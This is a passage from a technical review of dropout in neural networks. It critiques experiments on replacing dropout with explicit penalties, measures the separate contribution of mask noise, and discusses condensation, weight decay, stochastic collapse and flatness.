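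They compared them with dropout in the feed-forward layers, alone or combined with DropAttention or DropKey, two methods that apply dropout inside the attention block. A seven-layer Transformer classified images, and a two-layer one detected actions in video (THUMOS14, with features from two pretrained networks) and classified music (GTZAN). The drop rate was 0.2 throughout. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five seeds, in per cent, of mean average precision for THUMOS14 and accuracy for the other tasks. The table's last two columns compare dropout in the feed-forward layers alone with the two-layer formula of Arora and colleagues applied to the same layers.

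| Task | Best dropout | Best new penalty | Feed-forward dropout only | Two-layer formula, feed-forward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.45 ± 0.41 | 86.38 ± 0.44 | 85.14 ± 0.63 | 86.02 ± 0.51 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.11 ± 1.23 | 56.81 ± 2.84 | 59.01 ± 1.13 | 55.42 ± 1.37 |
| THUMOS14 (Kinetics features) | 64.58 ± 0.33 | 64.68 ± 0.36 | 64.53 ± 0.47 | 57.76 ± 0.90 |
| THUMOS14 (ActivityNet features) | 55.87 ± 0.61 | 56.51 ± 0.37 | 55.62 ± 0.74 | 48.44 ± 1.05 |
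| GTZAN | 85.00 ± 0.86 | 85.78 ± 0.65 | 85.00 ± 0.86 | 84.84 ± 0.43 |

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that their penalties match or outperform dropout. On CIFAR-10 the best penalty leads by 0.93 points, about 3.5 standard errors, but this compares the best of five penalty variants with the best of three dropout variants. On CIFAR-100 dropout leads by 2.3 points, which is only about 1.7 standard errors because the penalty's results varied so much between seeds. The other three gaps are at most 2 standard errors. The paper's closing discussion also calls the penalty on the values especially beneficial on CIFAR-100, where it scored 55.15%, almost four points below DropKey.

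No run left out both dropout and the penalties, so the table doesn't show how much either helps. The penalty may have done little. With the penalty on the values and the best learning rate, accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 85.92% and 86.38% while the penalty's weight varied by a factor of 50. Changing the learning rate by a factor of 5 or 10 lowered accuracy by 7 to 16 points.

The larger problem is that the formula isn't the dropout penalty. Agrawal and colleagues start from the part of the input that a mask removes, $(1-m_j)x_j$ for feature $j$, where $m_j$ is 1 if the feature survives and 0 if not. They need the average of $(1-m_j)(1-m_k)$ for every pair of features. For two different features this is $q^2$, because the features drop independently. For a feature paired with itself it is $q$, because $(1-m_j)^2 = 1-m_j$. They treat the two factors as independent in this case too, so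 they use $q^2$ everywhere. At $q=0.2$, their diagonal entries are 0.04 instead of 0.2.

Their second mistake is that the mask omits the factor $1/p$. They say they are modelling standard dropout, which multiplies the values it keeps by this factor. When the factor is included, the entries for different features average to zero and the diagonal entries become $q/p=0.25$. Omitting it therefore produces the interactions between features that they present as an extension of earlier work.

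With these slips, the formula for a linear layer with one output and contributions $c_r$ reduces to $\frac{q^2}{2}\bigl(\sum_r c_r\bigr)^2$, which penalises the size of the output regardless of how the features share it. The three earlier networks that fit a target of 1 have contributions $(1,0)$, $(0.5,0.5)$ and $(3,-2)$. At $q=0.2$, the formula assigns all three a penalty of 0.02, while the dropout penalties are 0.125, 0.0625 and 1.625. The formula therefore doesn't reproduce dropout's preference for some interpolating solutions over others.

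The two-layer formula of Arora and colleagues keeps that preference, so the last two columns come closer to testing whether the penalty can replace dropout. The penalty was slightly ahead on CIFAR-10 and level on GTZAN, but it lost by 3.6 points on CIFAR-100 and by about 7 on both versions of THUMOS14. These losses don't refute the theory either, because the formula assumes squared error and a layer that feeds the output directly. The layers tested here sit inside a deep network, and the penalty that Wei and colleagues derived for that case depends on the later layers and on the loss. Agrawal and colleagues also tuned the penalty's weight on validation data, whereas the theory fixes it. Their experiments show that simple deterministic penalties can compete with dropout on some tasks, but not that dropout's own penalty can.

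### Reading the penalty off the gradients

Replacing dropout with a penalty requires a formula for the penalty in advance. Rudoler and colleagues instead estimate a penalty from a trained network. If training has settled at a minimum of the loss plus some hidden penalty, the gradients of the loss and the penalty must cancel there. The loss gradient is easy to compute, so one can choose a family of candidate penalties and find the one whose gradient comes closest to cancelling it. The share of the squared loss gradient that the fitted penalty explains measures how well it fits.

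Their candidate for dropout was a plain ridge penalty, which explained only a small part of the gradient. Retraining with it, as described earlier, recovered none of dropout's gain on MNIST. The fitted coefficients for the ten networks in that test were between about $4\times10^{-10}$ and $1.1\times10^{-9}$, so small that the penalty had practically no effect. The retrained networks did worse than their dropout counterparts on all ten seeds and disagreed with them on a median of 1.7% of the test images. It would help to know how often two dropout runs with different masks disagree, since no replacement should be expected to match a dropout network more closely than another dropout run does.

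The method would be a good test of $R_1$, which Rudoler and colleagues didn't try as a candidate. At a minimum of $L$, $\nabla R_S$ and $\nabla R_1$ cancel exactly. In the two-unit example with $p=0.5$, the minimum is at $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$, where the gradients of $R_S$ and $R_1$ with respect to each contribution are $-\tfrac13$ and $+\tfrac13$. Fitting $R_1$ as the candidate should therefore give a coefficient of 1 in any network where the formula is exact, apart from scatter caused by mask noise.

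They also describe a version that works during training, which compares each step of a dropout run with the gradient on the same minibatch without dropout. The difference is the gradient of the penalty plus mask noise, and a fit over many steps averages out the noise. This would measure the penalty without retraining, although their own dropout results come from gradients at fixed weights, not from training steps.

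### How a replacement test goes wrong

Small data sets exaggerate the effect of dropout. In Zhang and Xu's test on 1,000 digits, dropout raised accuracy by more than nine percentage points. When they trained a larger network on MNIST with dropout on two layers, it raised accuracy by 0.6 points, from 98.1% to 98.7%. In the smaller test, a penalty could fall half a point short of dropout and still look like a match, but half a point is most of the gain on the larger problem.

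At a low enough learning rate, training with dropout has to match training with the penalty alone whenever the penalty formula is exact. Agreement at 0.005 therefore confirms the result in the small-rate limit but doesn't show what happens at the rates people use. It would be more informative to raise the learning rate until the two kinds of training give different results, and to report the rate at which that happens.

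Squared error is convenient for the theory but unusual for classification. Its penalty keeps its full strength on images the network already classifies correctly, whereas the cross-entropy penalty tends to fade as the network becomes confident, unless the network's outputs grow fast enough to compensate. The cross-entropy formula is also only approximate, so if the penalty fails to reproduce dropout, the cause could be the missing mask noise or the terms the approximation leaves out, and accuracy alone isn't enough to identify which.

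## Measuring what the random masks add beyond the penalty

Separating the effect of mask noise from errors in the penalty formula requires changing the noise while keeping the average loss the same. Wei and colleagues did this with a small modification of ordinary dropout.

### Averaging over several masks

Ordinary dropout draws one mask for each example in a minibatch. Wei and colleagues draw $k$ independent masks $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_k$ for each example, compute its loss under each mask, and train on the mean:

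$$\hat\ell_k(x)=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ell\bigl(f_\theta(x;\delta_j)\bigr).$$

This loss has the same average over masks for every $k$, so all the runs minimise the same average dropout loss $L$. The mask noise is the mean of $k$ independent fluctuations, so for a given minibatch its covariance falls from $\Sigma$ to $\Sigma/k$. Minibatch noise stays the same because the number of examples per step doesn't change.

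In the earlier two-unit example, the standard deviation of each weight at $\varepsilon=0.01$ falls from 0.024 with one mask per step to 0.004 with 32. If mask noise has no effect on generalisation, test performance shouldn't depend on $k$, the number of masks per step.

### Putting the noise back

If performance does change with $k$, adding the lost noise back should undo the change. Wei and colleagues draw two further masks for each example and subtract one masked gradient from the other. The difference averages to zero and has covariance $2\Sigma$. They add it to the $k$-mask gradient, multiplied by

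$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\Bigl(1-\tfrac1k\Bigr)},$$

which is about 0.61 at $k=4$. The total covariance is then $\frac1k\Sigma+\frac12\bigl(1-\frac1k\bigr)\cdot2\Sigma=\Sigma$, the same as for ordinary dropout. This matches the mean and covariance of the dropout gradient, though not its full distribution.

They also derived a simpler substitute for the noise from the linear term of the Taylor expansion behind the penalty. For one hidden layer it is

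$$\nabla_\theta\sum_r\eta_r h_r\,\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial h_r},$$

where $h_r$ is the activation of unit $r$, and $\eta_r$ is a random sign times $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. With dropout on several layers, the terms add up.

### Language models on small data sets

In their main experiments, Wei and colleagues trained an LSTM on Penn Treebank (about 0.9 million tokens) and WikiText-2 (about 2.1 million) to predict the next token. They applied dropout to the embedding, hidden and output layers at a drop rate of 0.4, and combined it with DropConnect, which drops individual weights instead of units.

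They measured performance by perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 100 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 100 tokens, so lower is better. The table gives the best validation perplexity each run reached.

| Training method | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 122.16 | 144.12 |
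| Tuned penalty on squared weights | 112.04 | 137.50 |
| Dropout, $k=32$ | 89.12 | 98.10 |
| Dropout, $k=8$ | 83.82 | 95.91 |
| Analytic penalty alone | 84.52 | 92.26 |
| Dropout, $k=8$, with substitute noise | 74.49 | 90.87 |
| Ordinary dropout, $k=1$ | 73.76 | 90.97 |
| Analytic penalty with substitute noise | 72.99 | 84.57 |

Reducing the mask noise made both models worse, and adding the noise back restored their performance. The first method, which used the difference of two masked gradients, brought the $k=4$ runs back to the level of ordinary dropout on both data sets.

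Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so the loss is a better scale for dividing up the gain. On Penn Treebank, ordinary dropout lowered the loss by 0.50 and dropout with 32 masks lowered it by 0.32, so about 37% of the gain came from the noise. On WikiText-2 the reductions were 0.46 and 0.38, and only 16% of the gain came from the noise. The penalty therefore accounted for most of the gain on both data sets.

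These shares may be too high, because Wei and colleagues used SGD with a learning rate of 30 and clipped any gradient longer than 0.35 for every $k$. Those settings are defaults for a model trained with ordinary, noisy dropout, and a less noisy gradient may need a different learning rate. Noise also makes gradients longer, so clipping shortens them more often at $k=1$ than at $k=32$, and the average step differs even though the average loss doesn't. Adding the noise back restores this effect too. The experiments therefore show that the noise causes the gap, but not whether it does so by scattering the weights or by changing the length of each step.

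### The analytic penalty is not an exact stand-in

The runs with the analytic penalty are harder to interpret than the $k$-mask runs. At a drop rate of 0.4, the penalty's coefficient in the Taylor expansion is $\frac{1-p}{2p}=\frac13$. Wei and colleagues list a coefficient of $\frac23$, so the penalty they added was twice as strong as the one they derived for dropout.

They also estimate the penalty, because the vocabulary is too large for the exact formula. For each prediction they draw a token from the model's own output probabilities, compute the gradient of that token's loss with respect to each hidden layer, multiply it by the activations, and sum the squares. This gives the right value on average. The gradient they train on is biased, because they treat the output probabilities as fixed when they sample, but they report that this doesn't seem to matter in practice. Sampling also adds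 some noise. With eight samples instead of one, the perplexity hardly changed on Penn Treebank (84.27) and rose to 94.73 on WikiText-2.

The penalty alone did better than dropout with 32 masks on both data sets. Wei and colleagues take this as confirmation that the penalty captures dropout's effect on the average loss. But an exact copy of that effect should do only about as well as dropout with very many masks. The double strength is one possible reason for the difference. The penalty with substitute noise also beat ordinary dropout on WikiText-2 by more than six points, so the penalty and noise together look more like a strong regulariser related to dropout than a copy of it. The combination also adds seven to eight times the running time of dropout per step.

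The penalty's weighting of outputs by the second derivative of the loss matters. When Wei and colleagues weighted all outputs equally and tuned the strength, the best perplexity on Penn Treebank was 108.76, little better than with the penalty on squared weights. A version built from the first derivative of the loss reached 84.06 after tuning, as good as the original. When they added noise to both, the first-derivative version reached only 79.54, against 72.99 for the original.

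It remains unclear why noise should help. Wei and colleagues mention a heuristic argument that noisy training drifts towards solutions where the noise is small. Mask noise depends on the first derivative of the loss with respect to the hidden layers, so this drift would make the loss less sensitive to changes in the activations. They also prove a bound on the gap between training and test loss for linear classifiers with cross-entropy loss, which shrinks as the first and second derivatives of the loss shrink. The bound is a reason to want small derivatives, but it doesn't show that noise produces them.

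### More text, less benefit from noise

Wei and colleagues then moved to WikiText-103, which has about 103 million tokens, and to Transformer-XL, a Transformer that can use information from earlier segments of a text. The drop rate was 0.1. On the full data set, the best validation perplexity was 29.45 without regularisation, 23.39 with ordinary dropout, 23.13 with two masks, 23.14 with four masks, and 24.12 with the analytic penalty. Reducing the noise with extra masks did no harm, so missing noise can't easily explain why the penalty did worse than dropout. Errors in the approximation are a likelier cause.

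On a random fifth of the data, perplexity was 46.05 with one mask, 46.07 with two and 47.40 with four. Halving the noise had almost no effect, and quartering it raised perplexity by 3%. That difference is small, and each result is a single figure with no measure of the variation between runs. There was also no run without dropout, so we can't tell what share of dropout's gain the 3% represents.

A third architecture, the QRNN (a recurrent network that trains faster than an LSTM), also did better with less noise on the full data. Its perplexity was 34.24 with one mask, 33.35 with two, 32.74 with four and 32.78 with eight. Wei and colleagues conclude that whether the noise helps depends on the size of the data set, not the architecture.

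The Transformer-XL runs support the first half of that conclusion, since they change the amount of data within one architecture. The second half is less well supported, because the experiments did not include an LSTM trained on WikiText-103 or a Transformer-XL trained on Penn Treebank. The two models also had different drop rates. The variance of the random factors is $(1-p)/p$, which is 0.67 for the LSTM and 0.11 for Transformer-XL, so removing the masks took away much less noise from Transformer-XL.

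### Later tests

Fort, Brock and colleagues repeated the $k$-mask test on images in *Drawing Multiple Augmentation Samples Per Image During Training Efficiently Decreases Test Error* (2021). They trained a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-100 with 64 images per batch and dropout on the final layer at a drop rate of 0.4, and averaged each gradient over several masks. Using more masks made the training loss fall faster but hardly changed test accuracy. They conclude that dropout's benefit in this network comes from the change in the average gradient.

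Their main subject was data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping of training images, which, like dropout, changes the average gradient and adds noise. They retuned the learning rate and training time for each number of augmented copies per image. With 16 copies, accuracy peaked at 74.3% after 128 epochs, and with the usual single copy at 74.1% after 256 epochs. Without augmentation it was 61.4%. So here the noise slightly reduced accuracy, and nearly all the benefit came from the changed average. Accuracy differed between numbers of copies mainly at large learning rates.

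An earlier result suggests the same. In *Multi-Sample Dropout for Accelerated Training and Better Generalization*, Inoue (2019) averaged the loss over several masks to speed up training, and found lower error than with ordinary dropout on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

Chizat and colleagues ran the reverse test, removing the penalty and keeping the noise. Dropout uses its mask twice in each step, in the forward pass to change the prediction and in the backward pass to determine which units get an update. For squared error in a two-layer network, the penalty exists only because both passes use the same mask. With independent masks, the average step is the same as in plain gradient descent, and only the noise is left.

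In one experiment, a two-layer ReLU network with 4,000 hidden units was trained with logistic loss to tell two classes of MNIST digits apart. Masking only the backward pass, which randomly thins the updates, came close to the performance of full dropout. Adding an independent mask in the forward pass did not improve performance and sometimes reduced it. Only using the same mask in both passes gave the full effect. On this task, then, the noise from masking only the backward pass gave most of dropout's benefit without any regularisation penalty.

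No one appears to have published a repeat of the $k$-mask test on a current large language model. The recent papers by Agrawal and colleagues and Rudoler and colleagues study penalties and don't vary the mask noise on its own. One reason may be that developers of large models have been removing dropout from pretraining. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) finds that, among models that see each training text once, those trained without dropout do better on language-modelling loss, on a test of grammar and, after further training, on answering questions. A model that never sees the same text twice has little opportunity to memorise it, so there is little memorisation for the penalty or the noise to prevent.

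### Why the results disagree

Zhang and Xu found that the penalty alone did nearly as well as dropout on 1,000 MNIST digits, but the LSTM on Penn Treebank lost more than a third of dropout's gain without the noise. The table compares the experiments.

| Network and data | Training set | Dropout | Effect of less mask noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Penn Treebank | 0.9 million tokens | Several layers, drop rate 0.4 | Much worse |
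| LSTM, WikiText-2 | 2.1 million tokens | Several layers, drop rate 0.4 | Worse |
| Transformer-XL, a fifth of WikiText-103 | About 21 million tokens | Drop rate 0.1 | Slightly worse at $k=4$ |
| Transformer-XL, WikiText-103 | 103 million tokens | Drop rate 0.1 | No loss |
| QRNN, WikiText-103 | 103 million tokens | Default settings | Better |
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 50,000 images | Final layer, drop rate 0.4 | Little change |
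| Two-layer network, MNIST | 1,000 images | Hidden layer, several drop rates | Little change |

Data size explains the trend among the language models but not the whole table, because the noise made little difference on MNIST with 1,000 images, the smallest training set here. Cross-entropy loss isn't enough to make the noise matter either, since the Wide-ResNet used it too. The number of dropout layers fits the results better, because the two image networks had dropout on one layer and the LSTM had it on several. But no experiment varied only the number of dropout layers.

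The amount of noise in the MNIST experiment is a more promising explanation. With a standard dropout layer, each of Zhang and Xu's full-batch steps would have averaged 1,000 masks. The LSTM on Penn Treebank was trained on batches of 20, so each step averaged 20 masks at $k=1$ and 640 at $k=32$. By this count, Zhang and Xu's ordinary dropout averaged over more masks than even the least noisy run on Penn Treebank, so the penalty left out hardly any noise. Their learning rates of 0.005 and 0.05 can't be compared directly with the LSTM's 30, since the scale of the gradients differs between networks.

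Batch size may also explain part of the difference in results between the two LSTM data sets. Wei and colleagues used batches of 40 on WikiText-2, so each step averaged twice as many masks as on Penn Treebank.

The conflict between the two MNIST results probably has more to do with the size of the penalty. Chizat and colleagues average their network's $m$ units to get its output, which makes the penalty of order $1/m$, or almost nothing at a width of 4,000. If the units' contributions instead have random signs and a size of order $1/\sqrt m$, the sum of their squares, and so the penalty, stays of order 1 however wide the network is. If Zhang and Xu started from even larger weights, as they did in other experiments, the penalty would have had a great deal to correct.

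Existing results can't separate these explanations, because almost every comparison between data sets also changes the network, the drop rate or the batch size. A direct test would run the $k$-mask procedure on Zhang and Xu's digits with batches of 20 and increasing learning rates, and retune the learning rate for each $k$. If the noise started to help there, its strength would explain the disagreement without differences in architecture or loss.

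## Checking whether dropout leads to simpler networks

Accuracy tests measure how much the penalty and the noise help, but not what kind of network dropout produces. Zhang and Xu argue that the penalty $R_1$ leads to simpler networks, in which many hidden units end up doing the same job. They present this effect, condensation, as a feature of dropout that SGD lacks.

### What condensation is

A network condenses when the input weights of its hidden units, including each unit's bias, line up along a few shared directions. Two ReLU units with the same direction act as one, because for any $\alpha>0$

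$$a_1\sigma(\alpha w^\top x)+a_2\sigma(w^\top x)=(\alpha a_1+a_2)\,\sigma(w^\top x).$$

A network of 1,000 ReLU units whose weight vectors point in only three directions computes the same function as a network with three units. With tanh units, merging those that share a direction is only approximate unless their weight vectors also have the same length.

Without dropout, condensation depends heavily on the initial weights. Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2025) explain in *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* that a very wide network with large initial weights can fit the data while its weights barely move. Units don't condense in this linear regime. With small initial weights, the units gather into a few groups early in training, and the number of groups grows as the fit improves.

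Condensation might improve generalisation because a condensed network has few effective parameters. The overview describes an "optimistic estimate", in which the number of examples needed to recover a function depends on the width of the narrowest network that can represent it, not the width of the network being trained. Training the narrow network directly isn't equivalent. In 50 runs at each width, networks of different widths stalled at similar loss values, but the wider ones got past them more often.

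### How the penalty favours shared directions

Suppose a network with two ReLU units should output 2 at each of two training points. If one unit contributes $(2,0)$ across the two points and the other $(0,2)$, the network fits both points and the squared contributions add up to 8. If both units contribute $(1,1)$, the fit is the same but the sum is 4. As before, an even split gives the smallest sum of squares at each point, so the penalty is lowest when the units contribute equally at every training point.

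Units with equal outputs must have aligned weights only if there are enough data. Where a ReLU unit is active, its output is linear in its input, and two points determine a line. So if two units are active on the same two one-dimensional inputs and have equal outputs on both, their input weights must point in the same direction. One point doesn't determine a line, which explains the exception Zhang and Xu report, that a network trained with dropout on a single data point doesn't condense. Similarly, $R_1$ can't align weights attached to pixels that are black in every training image, because those weights don't affect any output on the training data.

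Dropout's penalty doesn't reduce the number of active units, because the penalty is smaller when units are duplicated, as in matrix factorisation. The network is simple only in that its units' weight vectors point in few distinct directions.

### A theorem for one-dimensional inputs

With a single input and ReLU units, the network's output is a chain of straight segments. Each unit adds one kink, at the input where it switches on or off. Zhang and Xu's Theorem 1 concerns such a network with an extra linear term $ax+b$, to which dropout doesn't apply. Suppose the network fits all the training points exactly, and that at least one of these conditions holds:

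- The function changes between convex (bending upwards) and concave (bending downwards) more often than the data require.
- Two units that face the same way have kinks at different positions between the same two neighbouring data points, away from the ends of the data.

Then an arbitrarily small change to the weights keeps the exact fit and lowers $R_1$.

The proof constructs the change. An example for the second condition has data points at $-1$, 0, 1 and 2, and two units with slope 1 whose kinks are at 0.2 and 0.8. Sliding the kinks towards each other by equal amounts leaves the units' total at every data point unchanged and makes their contributions more equal.

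| Kink positions | Contributions at $x=1$ | Contributions at $x=2$ | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 1.8 and 1.2 | 5.36 |
| Both at 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 5.00 |

An unnecessary switch between convex and concave requires two units with output weights of opposite sign, whose contributions partly cancel. Suppose they contribute $-1.5$ and $0.5$ at some data point. Zhang and Xu tilt both units so that the contributions become, say, $-1.4$ and $0.4$. The total is still $-1$, but the sum of squares falls from 2.5 to 2.12. The two kinks move apart, towards the neighbouring data points. When the units face opposite ways, tilting them also adds a straight line to the output elsewhere, which the term $ax+b$ cancels.

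The theorem shows that a nearby solution has a lower $R_1$, and that the drop is proportional to the size of the change. A solution that meets either condition therefore can't be a stationary point of the average dropout loss, as long as no kink lies exactly on a data point. The theorem doesn't establish where training ends, how long it takes, or whether it gets stuck elsewhere.

The simplicity it describes is also fairly weak. In the journal version, Zhang and Xu conclude that an exact fit with the lowest possible $R_1$ has at most two kinks in each inner interval. With $n$ data points there are $n-3$ such intervals, so the limit is $2(n-3)$ kinks, or 14 for ten points. The proof also leaves the linear term unpenalised. Zhang and Xu note that two ReLU units could supply this term, but in an ordinary network dropout would penalise those units too.

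### Fitting curves from large initial weights

In their main experiments, Zhang and Xu fitted one-dimensional curves with networks of 1,000 units per hidden layer, using both tanh and ReLU units. The initial weights had a variance of about 0.25, which put the networks in the linear regime, and the keep probability was 0.9. Without dropout, the weights stayed near their initial values and the fitted curve oscillated between the data points. With dropout, the non-zero weights gathered along a few directions and the curve was much smoother. Networks with two hidden layers behaved the same way.

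These starting weights make the penalty large at first. A tanh unit can't contribute more than its output weight, so the squared contributions of the 1,000 units initially sum to at most about 250, and $R_1$ is at most about 14. Two groups of 500 identical units could represent the target, $\tanh(x-6)+\tanh(x+6)$, with a penalty of about 0.0002. A test with more usual initial weights would show whether dropout changes the outcome as much when the penalty starts out small.

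The most informative experiment changes the loss partway through training. Zhang and Xu trained a tanh network on $R_S$ alone for 200,000 iterations, until it fitted the data closely, then continued from the same weights with either the dropout loss or $R_S+R_1$. In both cases the network left the solution it had reached and condensed. The $R_S+R_1$ run had no random masks, so the penalty $R_1$ is enough to cause condensation here.

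To test whether any noise would do the same, they also trained without dropout on minibatches of two examples, and saw no significant condensation. They describe this run as SGD, but according to the appendix they used Adam, which rescales the step for each weight based on its recent gradients. The learning rate is also uncertain, since it is $10^{-3}$ in the figure caption and $10^{-4}$ in the appendix. One run with a different optimiser and a small learning rate is weak evidence about SGD in general. Minibatch noise also disappears once a network fits every example, so it has little time to affect a network that fits quickly in the linear regime.

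Zhang and Xu got a condensed network on this task in two ways, and the one using dropout was faster. With small initial weights and plain gradient descent, the network spent about 900,000 epochs near a saddle point, where the gradient almost vanishes. With dropout and large initial weights, the loss reached $10^{-5}$ in about 100,000 epochs.

### Larger networks and the effective ratio

To measure condensation in larger networks, Zhang and Xu define the effective ratio of a layer. They find the smallest set of directions for which every unit's input weights are nearly parallel to one of them, then divide the number of directions by the number of units. "Nearly parallel" means a cosine similarity above 0.95 (an angle of less than about 18 degrees). A ratio of 1 means that no two units share a direction.

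They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using Adam and batches of 128, with and without dropout at $p=0.5$ after each block. The ratio was lower with dropout in the two convolutional layers they plot. Both runs had minibatch noise, so the comparison isolates the effect of dropout, but not the effect of $R_1$. Dropout acted inside the network, where the exact formula for $R_1$ doesn't hold and Theorem 1 doesn't apply.

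The ratio is also an imperfect measure of simplicity because it ignores the size of the weights. A unit that contributes almost nothing still counts as a separate direction if its weights point in an unusual one. A stronger check would be to merge the units in each group and measure accuracy again. However, Xu and colleagues warn in their overview that such merging can damage a network that is only partly condensed.

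### Does simplicity cause better generalisation?

Zhang and Xu tested generalisation directly with a teacher–student setup, in which one network generates the data and another learns from them. The teacher has two tanh units and six free parameters, and the student has 1,000 tanh units and about 3,000 parameters. They trained students on different numbers of samples, averaging ten runs for each setting. With dropout, the student generalised well once it had more than six samples, but without dropout it generalised badly. This threshold matches the teacher's number of parameters, which agrees with the optimistic estimate.

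The result shows that dropout can find a simple function when the true function is simple. It is less informative about photographs or text, where nobody knows how many units the true function needs. The student also started in the linear regime, so dropout was compared with a network that could hardly learn new features. Dropout also shrinks the units' contributions while it aligns them, so the improvement could come from smaller contributions, fewer directions, or both. Small contributions by themselves limit how much the curve can oscillate between data points.

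The overview also reports a link between condensation and generalisation in Transformers. The task combines four simple arithmetic functions in pairs, with 14 of the 16 pairs in the training data. As the initial weights get smaller, the network condenses more and goes from memorising the training examples to solving the two unseen pairs. This is a correlation, since smaller initial weights also change much else about training. Like the teacher network, the task has a short underlying rule, so it is the kind of problem where a preference for simplicity is most likely to help.

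Simplicity can also hurt training and generalisation. The overview cites Boursier and Flammarion's example in which early condensation prevents a network from converging well. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reviews evidence that a bias towards simple features can worsen generalisation on difficult or noisy tasks. So condensation is a plausible reason for dropout's gains on data that a small network could fit, but these experiments don't show that it causes the gains on standard benchmarks.

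### Weight decay has a similar effect

*Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, reports that networks in the linear regime condense without dropout if the loss includes weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights. This makes condensation less distinctive of dropout. The main example is a 200-unit ReLU network fitted to four points, with a target of the same shape as Zhang and Xu's ReLU target.

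Training went through three stages. The network first fitted the data, and the training loss (without the weight-decay term) reached its minimum at epoch 447 with the units still pointing in many directions. The units' contributions then shrank until about epoch 16,000. After that, their directions drew together into tight groups by epoch 80,000. The test loss fell long after the network had fitted the training data.

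Weight decay prevents an exact fit, and the small error that remains turns each unit's direction towards one that correlates strongly with that error. There are at most $4n$ such directions for $n$ data points. As the weights shrink, the error grows and pulls the units towards these directions more strongly.

A short calculation shows why weight decay and the dropout penalty act alike. The smallest weight-decay penalty a ReLU unit can have while computing a given function is proportional to $|a_r|\,\|w_r\|$. If two units with positive output weights are active on the same data, one unit with weight vector $a_1w_1+a_2w_2$ can replace them. By the triangle inequality, the length of this vector is at most $a_1\|w_1\|+a_2\|w_2\|$, and it is less unless $w_1$ and $w_2$ point the same way. Splitting a unit into identical copies leaves the weight-decay penalty unchanged but lowers the dropout penalty.

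This result weakens the claim that dropout is special, but dropout still differs from plain SGD, because weight decay, like $R_1$, is part of the average loss and keeps its strength as the learning rate goes to zero. But people often combine SGD with weight decay, so a network trained without dropout may still condense.

### Minibatch noise can also simplify a network

*Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) presents a more direct challenge. It starts from regions of weight space that SGD can't leave once it has entered them. If two units in a layer have identical input and output weights, every minibatch gives them identical gradients, so they stay identical. Likewise, a unit whose weights are all zero stays at zero if its activation function passes through the origin.

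Minibatch noise can pull the weights towards such regions because the noise gets weaker as they approach. Suppose each step multiplies the distance to the region by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. The average distance across runs never changes, but a run with 50 steps of each kind ends with its distance multiplied by $0.75^{50}$, which is less than a millionth. Typical runs therefore collapse into the region, which is another effect that the average path hides. With enough noise, the weights can collapse into the region even if moving away would lower the loss.

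Chen and colleagues looked for this effect in a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. In several layers they found large groups of units with nearly identical input and output weights. This is a stricter condition than condensation, which only requires the input weights to share a direction. Larger learning rates generally left fewer distinct units, while the effect of batch size was irregular. Networks that trained for longer at a learning rate of 0.1 before a drop to 0.01 ended with fewer distinct units and higher test accuracy. Training longer at a high learning rate changes other things too, so this doesn't prove that having fewer distinct units caused the higher accuracy.

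They also analysed a two-layer linear network that learns from a noisy teacher. The network never learns a signal weaker than $\varepsilon\zeta^2/2$, where $\zeta$ is the strength of the gradient noise. This can prevent overfitting, because weak signals in the data are often noise. The threshold is proportional to the learning rate, so it vanishes as the rate goes to zero, as Zhang and Xu's contrast between dropout and SGD requires. At the learning rates people use, however, SGD can itself favour simple networks, and the batch-size-2 control was a poor test of this.

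Findings from 2026 conflict on how general this pull is. In *From Parallel to Sequential*, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) study Muon, an optimiser that takes equally large steps along all the main directions of a weight matrix's gradient. With full batches, networks trained with Muon learn many features in parallel, but small-batch noise makes them learn features one at a time. This sequential learning is a common explanation for why networks tend to learn simple functions.

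In contrast, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) find in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* that SGD noise slows learning in deep linear networks but doesn't change the order in which they learn features. SGD also ends at the same solution as gradient flow unless the labels are noisy. The noise in their model fades once the network has learned a feature, while in the linear model of Chen and colleagues it persists. Whether SGD simplifies a network may therefore depend on whether the network can fit its data exactly. Corlouer and colleagues also cite experiments by Vyas and colleagues on convolutional networks and Transformers that see new data at every step. Runs that switched from high to low noise reached the same solution as runs with low noise throughout.

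Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, prove that very wide two-layer ReLU networks trained with "noisy SGD" collapse onto a finite number of directions. The training they analyse includes weight decay and added Gaussian noise, although the title mentions only SGD. In the limit of infinite width and small steps, the minibatch noise averages out of their equations and only weight decay and the Gaussian noise remain. We can therefore learn more from their theorem about weight decay than about the randomness of minibatches.

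## Measuring flatness and deciding what it shows

Zhang and Xu's second explanation for dropout's gains is that the penalty $R_1$ leads to flatter solutions. Whether this is true depends on the measure of flatness, and some measures can give very different scores to two networks that compute exactly the same function.

### Three measures

Zhang and Xu mostly judge flatness by eye, from a plot. They draw a random direction $d$ with one Gaussian entry per weight and scale each part to the length of the matching part of the weights (a whole layer in a fully connected network, a single filter in a convolutional one). They then plot $R_S(\theta+\alpha d)$ against the step $\alpha$. The scaling cancels the effect of multiplying one layer by a constant and dividing the next by it, but not the effect of doing the same to the incoming and outgoing weights of a single unit in a fully connected layer.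 A random direction also gives only a rough average of the curvature. In a network with a million weights, it is nearly at right angles to any given steep direction, so one very steep direction barely affects the plot.

For their theory they use the trace of the Hessian of $R_S$, which adds up the curvature over all directions. At an interpolating solution under squared loss,

$$\operatorname{Tr}H=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_i)\|^2.$$

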